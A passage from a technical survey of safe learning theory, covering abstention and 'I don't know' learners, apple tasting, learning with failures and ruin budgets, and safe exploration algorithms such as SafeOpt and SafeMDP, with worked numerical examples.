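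For some infinite classes, errors and admissions of ignorance don't trade off gradually. If one item in an infinite supply is harmful, a learner allowed one error needs no admissions, but if no errors are allowed, no finite number of admissions is enough. If the class contains every possible limit on a continuous scale, no finite number of errors and admissions is enough.

All these bounds assume that some rule in the class is perfectly correct. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if the best rule may be wrong on up to l inputs, a learner allowed fewer than l errors may have to admit ignorance an unlimited number of times. For example, suppose a class has just one rule, which may have a single unknown exception. Any new input could be the exception, so a learner that must never err has to admit ignorance every time. Likewise, an engineer who knows the bridge's limit but suspects one undetected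 flaw in the deck would have to ask about every new load.

The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that suits a patient with unknown allergies, who falls ill from any dish containing at least one allergen. The learner sorts n ingredients into allergens, harmless ones and undecided ones. It calls a dish harmful if it contains a known allergen or at least two undecided ingredients, and harmless only if every ingredient is known to be harmless. If a dish has exactly one undecided ingredient and no known allergen, the learner says "I don't know", and the reply reveals whether that ingredient is an allergen. The learner never calls a harmful dish harmless, so all its errors are false alarms. If it makes M false alarms, M is at most n/2, and it says "I don't know" at most n − 2M times.

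The algorithm learns from its false alarms because in this model somebody tells it that the dish was safe, but a patient who sends a dish back usually doesn't find out.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in a model called apple tasting. The learner sees an apple and decides whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as errors, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions spam filters and courts as real cases. Users rarely check the messages that a filter blocks, and nobody learns whether a prisoner would have committed another crime if released.

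Helmbold and his co-authors showed how to convert a learner that always hears the answer into an apple taster. Suppose that the original learner tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. Over T rounds, the converted learner expects at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

errors. The square root comes from a compromise. The new learner follows the old one, except that it tastes each apple that it would have discarded with a small probability p. This adds at most pT rotten apples on average. When the old learner would wrongly discard a type of apple, the new one makes about 1/p such errors before a random taste reveals the truth, which gives M₋/p errors in all. The sum of pT and M₋/p is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋).

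If only one of infinitely many varieties is good, a learner with full feedback can discard every apple until it is told that it discarded a good one. It then never tastes a bad apple (M₊ = 0) and discards only one good one (M₋ = 1). Over 10,000 rounds, the apple taster tries one apple in a hundred and makes at most 200 errors on average. Helmbold and his colleagues also proved a lower bound, which is 25 errors in this case. If instead one variety is bad and all the others are good, the learner can taste everything until it finds the bad variety, making a single error. Both classes have a Littlestone dimension of 1, so the dimension cannot explain the difference.

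Raman and colleagues introduce a measure, the effective width, that determines how the lowest achievable number of errors grows. It is defined using trees of possible sequences of apples. At each point the next apple may be good or rotten, every branch fits some rule in the class, and a branch ends once it has included w good apples. The effective width W is the smallest w for which these trees have a maximum depth. If W is 1, the number of errors stays below a constant, however long the learner runs. If W is finite but larger than 1, the number grows as √((W − 1)·T). If W is infinite, it grows in proportion to T. For a learner that is always told the answer, the number of errors either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T.

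Every finite class has an effective width of 1, by an argument similar to the enumeration algorithm. Suppose the learner eats an apple whenever at least one remaining rule implies that it is good. It never discards a good apple, and each rotten one it eats eliminates at least one rule, so it eats at most |H| − 1 rotten apples. A KWIK learner would have asked a question each time this learner eats a rotten apple. This constant bound can be too large to matter in practice. With one good variety among a million, it is 999,999, while the random strategy makes only about 200 errors in 10,000 rounds.

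If the learner may not taste even one rotten apple, it can taste only apples that are good according to every remaining rule. It already knows that these apples are good, so it learns nothing from tasting them. The engineer who may not break any components is in the same position.

When no rule in the class is perfect, Raman and colleagues measure regret against the best rule in the class. They prove that the smallest achievable regret over T rounds lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT·ln T), where L is the Littlestone dimension. This settled a question that Helmbold and his co-authors had left open. It also means that an apple taster cannot learn limits on a continuous scale, for which L is infinite, when an adversary chooses the order of the examples.

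The order in which the learner judges items greatly affects how many errors it makes. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that sees all n items in advance and chooses which to judge next. When some rule judges every item correctly, there are four possible error rates. The number of errors can stay below a constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n. The last rate applies only to classes with infinite VC dimension. For drug doses with an unknown safe limit, the learner can start with the lowest dose and work upwards. Its first error shows that all higher doses are harmful, so it makes one error in total. As in the egg puzzle with one egg, the learner still needs that one failure to find the limit, even though it chooses the order.

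The apple tasting model reflects the fact that some things can be learned only through exposure. But it counts tasting a rotten apple and rejecting a good one as equally bad errors, and the taster always continues to the next apple unharmed.

### Abstaining when most inputs are ordinary

A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" many times because an adversary chooses every input. Recent work on abstention considers a milder setting, in which most inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the rest. The correct answers always follow one rule in the class. Errors count on every input, but abstentions count only on inputs drawn from the distribution. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted, so it cannot calculate how many of its abstentions counted against it, as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy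 Settings* (2025) points out.

A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give an algorithm that resembles halving. It measures the remaining uncertainty as

ρ₀ + β·ρ₁ + β²·ρ₂ + … + β^d·ρ_d,

where ρⱼ is the probability that the remaining rules can produce every possible pattern of answers on j fresh ordinary inputs, d is the VC dimension, and β is a number that the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner works out how much uncertainty each answer would leave. It abstains if both would leave a lot, and otherwise gives the answer that would leave more. An error then cuts the total by at least a quarter. The total starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3)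 errors. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 1 and β equal to a million rounds, this means at most 48 errors and, on average, at most two needless abstentions.

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that if the learner doesn't know the distribution, errors and needless abstentions together can grow at least as fast as √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1. In their construction, the T rounds are divided into about √T blocks of √T rounds each. One block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the adversary supplies the others, but all the blocks look alike to the learner. In each block, about one input in √T has a positive answer, and earlier blocks give no clue to which one. If the learner abstains, there is a chance of about 1/√T that it is in the ordinary block, where abstaining counts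 against it. If it answers "negative", its chance of being wrong is also about 1/√T until the positive input has appeared. Either way, it loses about 1/√T per round, or about √T overall.

The best rates for this case were found in 2026. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first algorithms that work for every class of finite VC dimension d when the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. If errors and abstentions are balanced, both grow roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or about 32,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Blanchard and colleagues then lowered this to √(dT), or 1,000 in a million rounds when d = 1. More generally, for any 0 ≤ α < 1, their learner makes on the order of T^α errors and d·T^(1−α) needless abstentions. They prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor for every class.

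At α = 0 the number of errors stays below a constant, but the learner may abstain on a fixed share of all ordinary inputs, however long it runs. The guarantee still allows errors, so it would not be enough if one error were fatal. The motivating example Blanchard and colleagues give is a processor that guesses which branch of a program will come next and starts on it early. A wrong guess wastes some computing time.

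The guarantees weaken when the adversary can react to the learner. For linear classifiers with p parameters, the error bound over T rounds then includes a term of order p⁵·(log T)⁵. With p = 2 and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million if the hidden constant is 1, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative.

Blanchard and colleagues also consider a learner that is not told the right answer when it abstains. If the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the trade-off stays the same up to constant factors, which is encouraging for machines that decline a task and never learn how it would have gone. But the result depends on some errors being permitted, because the learner updates its rules only after making one.

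### When the answer comes from a trial

In all these models, an answer affects the score and what the learner knows, but does no lasting damage to the learner's situation. KWIK comes closest to dealing with actions. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, which is why Li and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and colleagues, 2011), a longer version of their paper, applies KWIK to learners that need to learn from little experience.

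Li and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network from one side to the other. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of its known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. An agent that simply guesses the weights may take the same suboptimal route forever, because its guess fits everything it has seen. A KWIK learner recognizes that its experience doesn't determine the cost of one link, so it provisionally assumes that the cost is zero, tries a route through that link, and discovers the lowest-cost path. With d features, it takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

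When the agent in this example has to say "I don't know", it goes to look. Rmax, an earlier algorithm that Li and colleagues use as a model, likewise encourages the agent to visit states it doesn't know well yet. This works in the network because the worst outcome is an expensive trip, after which the agent starts again. By the same reasoning, the cleaning robot on its landing would sweep the edge of the stairs. A bound on the number of "I don't know" answers then limits how many times the robot tries something unknown, but it might fall on any of those trials.

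Requiring a KWIK learner to predict accurately does not stop a robot from falling off an edge, because a robot that has fallen can still predict its rewards perfectly. A designer could have the robot avoid whatever it does not know instead of exploring it. The robot would then be safe, but when it said "I don't know" about the edge, it would get no answer unless somebody else already knew what was there.

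## How many failures must a learner suffer if it can survive them?

### When a failure ends the episode

In the masked MDPs of Reboul and colleagues, an invalid action costs the learner only the rest of the episode. For d unknowns, H steps per episode and T episodes, they construct a problem on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(H/4)·min(T, d − 1).

The problem amounts to a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which is valid. Behind the valid door, the learner earns 1 per step until the episode ends. Every other door leads to the cemetery state, so a wrong choice forfeits all H units of reward. A wrong door returns the same score, −1/√d, wherever the valid door is. A failure therefore rules out only the door tried, and no strategy beats trying the doors in any order without repeats. If the valid door is equally likely to be any of N doors, the learner fails (N − 1)/2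 times on average. With d = 20 and H = 100 there are 19 doors, so the learner expects nine failures and loses 900 units. The general formula gives only 475 because the proof rounds down to cover all values of T and d in one expression. The proof needs at least two doors, so it applies only when d is at least 3.

In the egg-dropping puzzle, the tester can infer something from each result about all the levels above or below, but doors have no such order. Actions that share features are easier to classify. If the third action combines the features of the first two, whose scores are −0.3 and 0.5, its score must be their sum, 0.2, so the learner knows it is valid without trying it.

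The loss from a failure depends on when it happens. In another example from the same paper, some of the wrong doors open onto a corridor instead of the cemetery. In the corridor, the learner earns nothing on the first step and 1 on each later step, and at the last step it can try any of the original doors again. With H = 100, choosing a door to the cemetery at the start loses 100 units, while a wrong choice at the end of the corridor loses only 2, one for the first step and one for the last. The paper's optimistic algorithm never takes the corridor to test doors there, because it assigns a value of 100 to every untried door, which might be the valid one, and at most 99 to the corridor.

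Reboul and colleagues propose an alternative, λ-planning, which weighs the reward a policy could forgo against its chance of gaining information. For each policy, the algorithm takes the highest total reward still conceivable, subtracts what the policy would earn before reaching an untested action, and divides by the probability of reaching one. It then follows the policy with the lowest ratio. In the example, the ratio is 100 at the first door and 100 − 98 = 2 at the end of the corridor. Expected regret is at most the sum of these ratios, counted once for each unknown the learner resolves. Once the learner has found the corridor, 20 remaining unknowns add at most 40 units of expected regret instead of 2,000.

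The corridor example was designed to favour planning. In simulations on 1,000 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, the two algorithms performed about equally well when they started from scratch. λ-planning had a clearer advantage when the learner began with a nearly correct idea of which actions were valid.

Both algorithms rely on an exact score after every attempt, so they can rule out an action after one failure. This suits building design, one of the applications Reboul and colleagues mention, where an action refines a plan and an expensive simulation checks whether the plan still meets its constraints. It doesn't suit a machine that injures somebody on one use in fifty, because the machine may work for a long time before it injures anyone.

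### When damage is random

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) treats random damage as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms. Here each use of an arm does damage with some unknown probability, and the learner sees only whether damage occurred.

If no risk is acceptable, the learner can discard an arm the first time it does damage. This rule never discards a perfectly safe arm, and each unsafe arm does damage exactly once. An arm with a 2% risk takes 50 uses on average to do damage. Castellano and colleagues count all of these uses as *exposure*, whether or not they did damage. Expected exposure stays below a fixed number however long the learner runs, whereas regret in ordinary bandit problems has to keep growing.

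Suppose that five of 20 arms have a 2% risk, the rest are safe, and the learner picks at random among the arms it hasn't discarded. Its expected exposure is 5 × 50 = 250 uses, with five accidents. Finding all five arms takes longer, because the learner also spends time on the safe ones. With M unsafe arms, each with a risk of at least μ_low, the average total is at most

(1/μ_low)·[M + (K − M)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)],

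or 1,963 uses in this case. (The published theorem has ln(M + 1) in place of the sum, which makes the bound slightly too small.)

The expected time is finite, but the learner cannot tell when it has finished. An arm with a 0.1% risk of damage per use has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 uses without damage. To declare the remaining arms safe with any confidence, the learner would need to know the smallest risk that an unsafe arm can have.

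If the designer tolerates a risk up to some limit μ, a single accident is no longer enough to rule out an arm. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test based on the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. After each use of an arm, the test compares how probable the arm's record would be if its risk were μ with how probable the record would be if the risk were lower, at μ − ε. It discards the arm once the first probability is at least 1/α times the second. The designer chooses the gap ε and the error rate α.

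Suppose the limit is 10%, the gap is 5 percentage points and the error rate is 5%. The ratio starts at 1, and the test discards the arm when the ratio reaches 20. Each accident doubles the ratio, because an accident is twice as likely at a risk of 10% as at 5%. Each harmless use multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, so it takes about 13 harmless uses to cancel one accident. Four accidents in a row raise the ratio only to 16, so it takes at least five to discard the arm. Five are enough if they happen within the first 13 uses.

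An arm with a risk of exactly 10% takes much longer to fail the test. The logarithm of its ratio rises on average by

kl = μ·ln(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ)·ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε))

per use, which is 0.0207 here. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00, and this takes at least 145 uses on average. The last accident can carry the ratio past 20, almost to 40, so the average may be as high as 179. Castellano and colleagues give an upper bound of 146, which leaves out most of this overshoot. An arm with a risk of 50% lasts only 10 to 12 uses on average.

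| Gap ε | Error rate α | Average uses before discarding an arm with a 10% risk | Average accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 145–179 | 15–18 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 223–257 | 22–26 |
| 0.025 | 5% | 729–799 | 73–80 |

Faster detection means discarding more safe arms. An arm with a risk of 5% or less has at most a 5% chance of being discarded in the first row of the table and at most 1% in the second. The theorem gives no such bound for arms with risks between 5% and 10%. The average change in the logarithm becomes positive at a risk of about 7.2%, so the test eventually discards every arm above that level, even though the designer's limit allows risks up to 10%. Narrowing the gap keeps more of these arms but leads to many more accidents.

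### When damage comes later

An action can make damage unavoidable several steps before it happens. To deal with this, Castellano and colleagues extend their approach to MDPs with a *barrier function*, B*(s, a). It is 0 if some policy is certain to avoid damage after action a in state s, and −∞ if every policy carries some risk. The learner starts with B = 0 everywhere. When it tries a in s and arrives in s′, it makes the update

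B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + ln(1 − D) + max B(s′, a′),

where D is 1 if damage occurred and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all actions a′. Since ln 0 is −∞, the learner rules out an action permanently if it does damage or leads to a state in which every action is already ruled out.

Suppose a car on an icy road can brake, steer left or steer right, but will crash whatever it does once it is one step from a wall. After three crashes, one for each action, the learner has ruled out every action from that position. If every action from one step further back leads to that position, the learner rules those out too, without another crash. It continues working backwards in this way until it reaches a position from which the car can still stop.

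Let n be the number of state-action pairs, ρ the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome, and L the greatest number of steps before an unsafe action can reveal itself through damage. The learner completes the barrier after an expected number of trials of at most

(L + 1)·(n/ρ)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n),

again with a sum where the published theorem has a logarithm. For ten states, four actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 3, this is about 6,850 trials. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. They also argue that finding the safe actions takes far fewer trials than finding the best ones, because the learner needs to know only whether damage is possible and not how good each action is. The advantage disappears if damage is very rare. With ρ at one in a million, the same bound is about 685 million.

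The theorem also assumes that the learner can try any action in any state on demand, so after every crash somebody has to repair the car and put it back on the road at a random position, which is easy only in a simulator. Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot learned the barrier over two million episodes, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. A learner that used this barrier then reached a target in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. A standard learner reached it in only 49 runs after 20,000 episodes and 49 after 50,000. But the comparison doesn't count the two million episodes spent learning the barrier.

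The same method can allow a fixed number of accidents per run if the learner includes the number it has left as part of the state. The barrier may then allow a robot with three accidents left to take a risky action, but forbid a robot with none left from taking it in the same place.

### When losses use up a budget

An allowance for accidents can only shrink, but an investor can earn back lost money. In *Open Problem* (2019), Filipo Perotto and his co-authors proposed the *survival bandit*, a bandit problem in which losses can be earned back, and asked how to define regret for it and what strategy would be best. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama gave the first answers to both questions in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022).

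The learner starts with a budget B and adds each reward, which lies between −1 and 1, to it. Ruin occurs at the first round t for which

B + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_t ≤ 0,

where X₁, X₂ and so on are the rewards, and the learner then has to stop for good. In a medical trial, each round is a patient, a cure counts as a positive reward and a harmful side effect as a negative one. An ethics committee might set B before the trial begins.

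Suppose an arm wins one unit with probability p, loses one with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. Let r be the chance that a learner with a budget of 1 is eventually ruined if it always uses this arm. A loss ruins it at once. A win leaves it with 2 units, and it must then fall by one unit twice to be ruined, which has probability r². So r = q + p·r² + (1 − p − q)·r, which gives r = q/p if p is greater than q. A learner with a budget of B must fall by one unit B times, so its chance of ruin is (q/p)^B. If q is at least as large as p, ruin is certain in the long run.

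Now suppose that the budget is 1 and there are two medicines. The better one has p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the worse one has these probabilities reversed, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Always using the better medicine leads to ruin with probability 0.5. Starting with the worse one and switching after one round raises this to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.725. Any rule for the first choice will pick the worse medicine at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements, where the chance of ruin is therefore at least 0.6125. The better medicine gains an average of 0.3 per round, so the lower chance of survival reduces the expected gain by about 0.034 per round, or 34,000 units in a million rounds.

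In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner making the same mistake would lose 0.6 units on average, whatever the horizon. Standard algorithms can therefore try every arm early on, and their total regret grows only as the logarithm of T. Riou and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for survival bandits. For every policy, there is some set of arms on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

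They therefore look for policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that any policy that does better on some arms must do worse on others. They start with a family of policies called EXPLOIT, which divide the budget among the arms in advance and stop using an arm once its losses have used up its share. The learner is ruined only if every arm uses up its share, so its chance of ruin is the product of the arms' chances of doing so. In the table, two medicines share a budget of 10. One has p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, while the other would always use up its share eventually.

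| Shares of medicines 1 and 2 | Chance of ruin if medicine 1 is better | Chance of ruin if medicine 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.2% | 50% |

A learner that knew which medicine was better would give it the whole budget and face only a 0.1% chance of ruin. Riou and colleagues prove that, for any given division of the budget, any policy with a lower chance of ruin than EXPLOIT on some arms has a higher chance on others.

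The safest arm may not be the one that earns the most. Suppose a mild medicine has p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, and a strong one has p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The mild medicine is safer, because its wins outnumber its losses by ten to one, but it earns only 0.09 per round against 0.3 for the strong one. If each gets five units of budget, the strong medicine has a 1 in 32 chance of using up its share. An EXPLOIT policy then never uses it again, however large the total budget becomes. Even the best EXPLOIT policy therefore misses out on about 6,600 units on average over a million rounds.

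The remedy is to divide the budget again once it has grown. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE does this when the budget first exceeds B²·ln T, again at twice that level, and so on. With an initial budget B of 10 and a million rounds T, it first redivides the budget at about 1,380 units. Arms that the learner had given up get another chance, and by then a run of bad luck is very unlikely to ruin it. Riou and colleagues prove that this algorithm is Pareto-optimal for total reward over long horizons if every reward is −1, 0 or 1. For other rewards between −1 and 1, they extend the bound on ruin but not the proof of Pareto-optimality.

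Pareto-optimality is a weak guarantee, since every row of the table is Pareto-optimal with respect to ruin, even the one with a 50% chance of ruin. The learner therefore has to choose the shares using prior knowledge of the arms or a preference for treating them equally. If one of the K arms never loses, the learner can get a much stronger guarantee, even without knowing which arm it is. By always choosing the arm with the best average so far, it loses at most one unit on each of the other arms, so it can never be ruined if its budget is larger than K − 1.

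### What counts as a sample and what counts as a failure

The numbers in these results measure different things.

| Setting | One sample | One failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked MDP | An episode of H steps | An invalid action | No reward until the next episode |
| Unsafe arms | One use of an arm | An accident | The learner continues unharmed |
| Barrier function | One action in a state drawn at random | An accident | Somebody resets the system |
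| Survival bandit | One round | Ruin | The learner stops for good |

A hundred samples can therefore mean 100 uses of a machine or, with episodes of 100 steps, up to 10,000 actions. Exposure also includes harmless uses of unsafe arms. In the example with a 10% limit, an exposure of 145 to 179 uses includes only 15 to 18 accidents.

In the survival bandit, a single loss is not a failure, and later gains can cancel it. A trial with 500 cures and 480 serious reactions can end with a larger budget than it started with. A committee that objects to the reactions themselves would have to count them separately, as Castellano and colleagues count accidents. A learner that has an accident can avoid that arm afterwards, but a ruined learner has no rounds left in which to use what it has learned.

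## How can a learner explore outward from what it knows to be safe?

### One certified step at a time

An engineer who must never break a component can test only those already known to be safe, so a test that shows only whether the component breaks teaches the engineer nothing new. A strain gauge would also show how close the component came to breaking. If a learner can measure a safety margin like this, and knows how quickly the margin can change between similar options, it can work out that some untried options are safe.

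Let f(x) be the safety margin of option x, so that x is safe if f(x) is at least 0. The learner starts at an option it knows to be safe and assumes that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. After measuring f(x), it knows that every option within a distance of f(x)/L is also safe. It can then move to the edge of that zone, measure again and extend the zone.

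Suppose the true margin is f(x) = 1 − x/2, so the boundary lies at x = 2, and measurements are exact. The learner starts at x = 0 and assumes L = 1. Its first trial gives a margin of 1, so it can conclude that everything up to x = 1 is safe. A trial at x = 1 gives a margin of 0.5, which extends the known safe zone to 1.5. In general, a trial at x extends the zone to x + (1 − x/2) = 1 + x/2, which is half as far from the boundary as x. After n trials the remaining distance is 2/2ⁿ, so eight trials bring the edge of the zone to within 0.01 of the boundary.

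The true margin falls by 0.5 per unit. For any assumed L of at least 0.5, each trial multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.5/L.

| Assumed bound L | Zone after the first trial | Trials to come within 0.01 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | up to 4 | the second trial may be fatal |
| 0.5 | up to 2 | 1 |
| 1 | up to 1 | 8 |
| 10 | up to 0.1 | 104 |

Overestimating L slows exploration roughly in proportion to the overestimate, but underestimating it can be fatal. With L = 0.25, the learner believes after one trial that it can safely go as far as x = 4, where the margin is actually −1. A more careful learner would first take a short step to x = 0.1, measure 0.95 and notice that the margin is falling at twice the maximum rate it had assumed. This check works only if the margin changes as steeply near the seed as it does elsewhere.

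### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) extends the scheme to noisy measurements with an algorithm called SafeOpt. The learner repeatedly picks one of finitely many options x and receives a noisy measurement of its value f(x). It wants to find the option with the highest value without ever picking one whose value is below a threshold h. In one of the paper's applications, the options are ways of stimulating an injured spinal cord, and the value is the response of the leg muscles.

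SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, usually smooth ones. After some measurements, the process gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every option. The standard deviation is typically small near options that the learner has tried and large far from them. From these numbers SafeOpt computes a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) that enclose the true value with high probability. Each round has four steps:

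1. Add to the safe set every option x′ for which l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set, where d is the distance between options.
2. Find the *expanders*, which are safe options x with u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set. A good result at an expander could certify something new.
3. Find the potential maximisers, which are safe options whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the safe set.
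4. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, try the option with the widest gap between its bounds.

For example, let h = 0 and L = 1, and suppose a safe option has bounds of 0.2 and 0.8. It certifies every option within a distance of 0.2, and it is an expander if some uncertified option lies within 0.8.

The expanders matter because a learner may have to try poor options to reach a good one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the safe option with the highest upper bound. That rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-value options at the edge of the safe set and so never found the better ones beyond them. On 100 random functions over a grid of 2,500 points, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best value it could safely reach.

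### The safely reachable set

If the learner can know f only to within ε, then from a set S of safe options it can certify at most

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

Starting from the seed S₀ and applying this rule until it adds nothing more gives the *safely reachable set*, R̄_ε(S₀). In the example with f(x) = 1 − x/2 and L = 1, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 moves the end of this set from 2 to 1.8. If the options are also 0.25 apart, the set ends at 1.5, because the margin there is too small to certify the next option. With L = 10 and the same spacing, the learner could never leave its seed.

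Sui and colleagues measure success against f*_ε, the highest value in this set. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never picks an unsafe option and, from round t* onwards, can name an option whose value is within ε of f*_ε. Here t* is the smallest t for which

t/(β_t·γ_t) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε².

The constant C depends on the noise, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about f. The width of the bounds depends on β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·ln³(t/δ), where B limits how irregular f may be. The number of reachable options appears because learning proceeds in stages, and the safe set can grow at most once for each reachable option. While the set stays the same, the bounds on the expanders keep tightening. Once these bounds are all tighter than ε, either the set grows or it already contains everything in R̄_ε(S₀).

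The bound on t* is far too large to be a practical estimate. With 100 reachable options, ε = 0.1, 95% confidence, and a variance of 1 for both the noise and the prior, t* exceeds 10¹⁴. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably, but a designer who tightens them beyond what the theorem permits loses the proof of safety.

The evidence for SafeOpt's speed comes from experiments. Using recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose a harmful setting. In a test with film ratings that counted below-average films as unsafe, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation.

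*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to flying robots. The search starts from a controller setting known to be safe, and any setting that performs below a fixed level counts as unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits. A new setting must satisfy all of them, but the evidence for each limit can come from a different safe setting.

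Designers rarely know L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises earlier methods for adding this critical parameter and for requiring a finite grid of options, and uses the Gaussian process directly instead. Sui and colleagues had already suggested something similar: certifying an option when its own lower bound is at least h. Their theorem still holds with this change, but its bound then depends on the total number of options instead of the number of reachable ones. The designer still has to make an assumption, because the choice of Gaussian process now determines how much a measurement reveals about other options.

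*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) bounds the number of measurements for continuous ranges of options. Its learner keeps a pessimistic set of points that are almost certainly safe, and an optimistic set that almost certainly contains every safe point. It measures only points in the pessimistic set where its uncertainty is at least ε, so that every measurement provides enough information.

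### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt can pick any certified option at any time, but a rover has to drive to a place to examine it, and may not be able to drive back. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed restricting a learner to policies that can, with high probability, recover from any state they visit. Sui and colleagues point out that such policies do not always exist and that the method is not guaranteed to converge. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause write in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) that the method also has to solve a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small problems.

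Turchetta and colleagues reduce this cost by treating safety and the ability to return as separate questions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads, but does not know how safe each state is. It can take a noisy measurement of the safety of any state it visits. From a set S of states that it can already visit safely, it may extend its range only to

R_ε(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R_return(S).

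R_safe(S) contains the states the learner can certify as safe from measurements in S, as in SafeOpt. R_reach(S) contains the states it can enter in one step from S. R_return(S) contains the states from which it can get back to S through certified states only.

A rover on the rim of a crater can slide down the inner slope but cannot climb back up, and the only way out is a ramp on the far side. Even if the rover has certified from the rim that the crater floor is flat and firm, it has to stay on the rim until it has also certified the whole ramp, though it doesn't need to have driven up the ramp before.

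In each round, SafeMDP chooses the expander with the greatest uncertainty and takes the shortest safe path to it. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never enters an unsafe state or gets stuck, and that it eventually certifies everything in R̄_ε(S₀) and nothing outside R̄₀(S₀). They believe this was the first proof of full exploration in an MDP with a safety constraint. The seed can be a single safe state where the rover can stay. If it contains several states, safe paths within the seed must connect them.

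The proof assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that safety changes gradually. The cleaning robot on its landing violates the first assumption because its falls are random, so its designer would have to include the risk of falling in the measure of safety. The second assumption fails if safety is measured by the height of the floor under the wheels, which changes abruptly at the edge of a staircase and so gives no warning. The distance to the edge changes gradually, so a robot with a sensor for it could use the method.

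### Finding the best safe option

A learner that only needs to find the best option can waste many trials on expanding its safe set. Suppose several drugs are being tested, and a low dose of each is known to be safe. SafeOpt may raise the dose of a weak drug to its safe limit, even when the results already show that no safe dose of it could be the most effective. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies how many measurements are needed to find the drug with the greatest effect at a safe dose.

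In their simplest model, a dose a of drug i has an average effect of aθᵢ and an average toxicity of aμᵢ, and toxicity must not exceed γ. The highest safe dose is therefore γ/μᵢ, with an effect of γθᵢ/μᵢ. Let Δᵢ be the difference between this effect and that of the best drug, which has index *. If all measurements have noise of variance 1, any learner that names the best drug with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least

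(2/3)·ln(1/(2.4δ))·Σ (1 + θ*²/μ*² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²)/Δᵢ²

measurements, where the sum is over all the other drugs. The 1 in the numerator reflects the ordinary difficulty of comparing effects. The other two terms arise because the learner doesn't know the safe doses. At the highest safe dose of drug i, noise of size w in the toxicity reading shifts the estimate of μᵢ by wμᵢ/γ, which shifts the estimated effect by wθᵢ/μᵢ.

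Wang and colleagues simulated up to 20 drugs. The best had a safe effect of 1, the second 0.6 and the rest 0.2. With ten drugs, γ = 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of 57 measurements, and just over half of them are due to the unknown safety limits.

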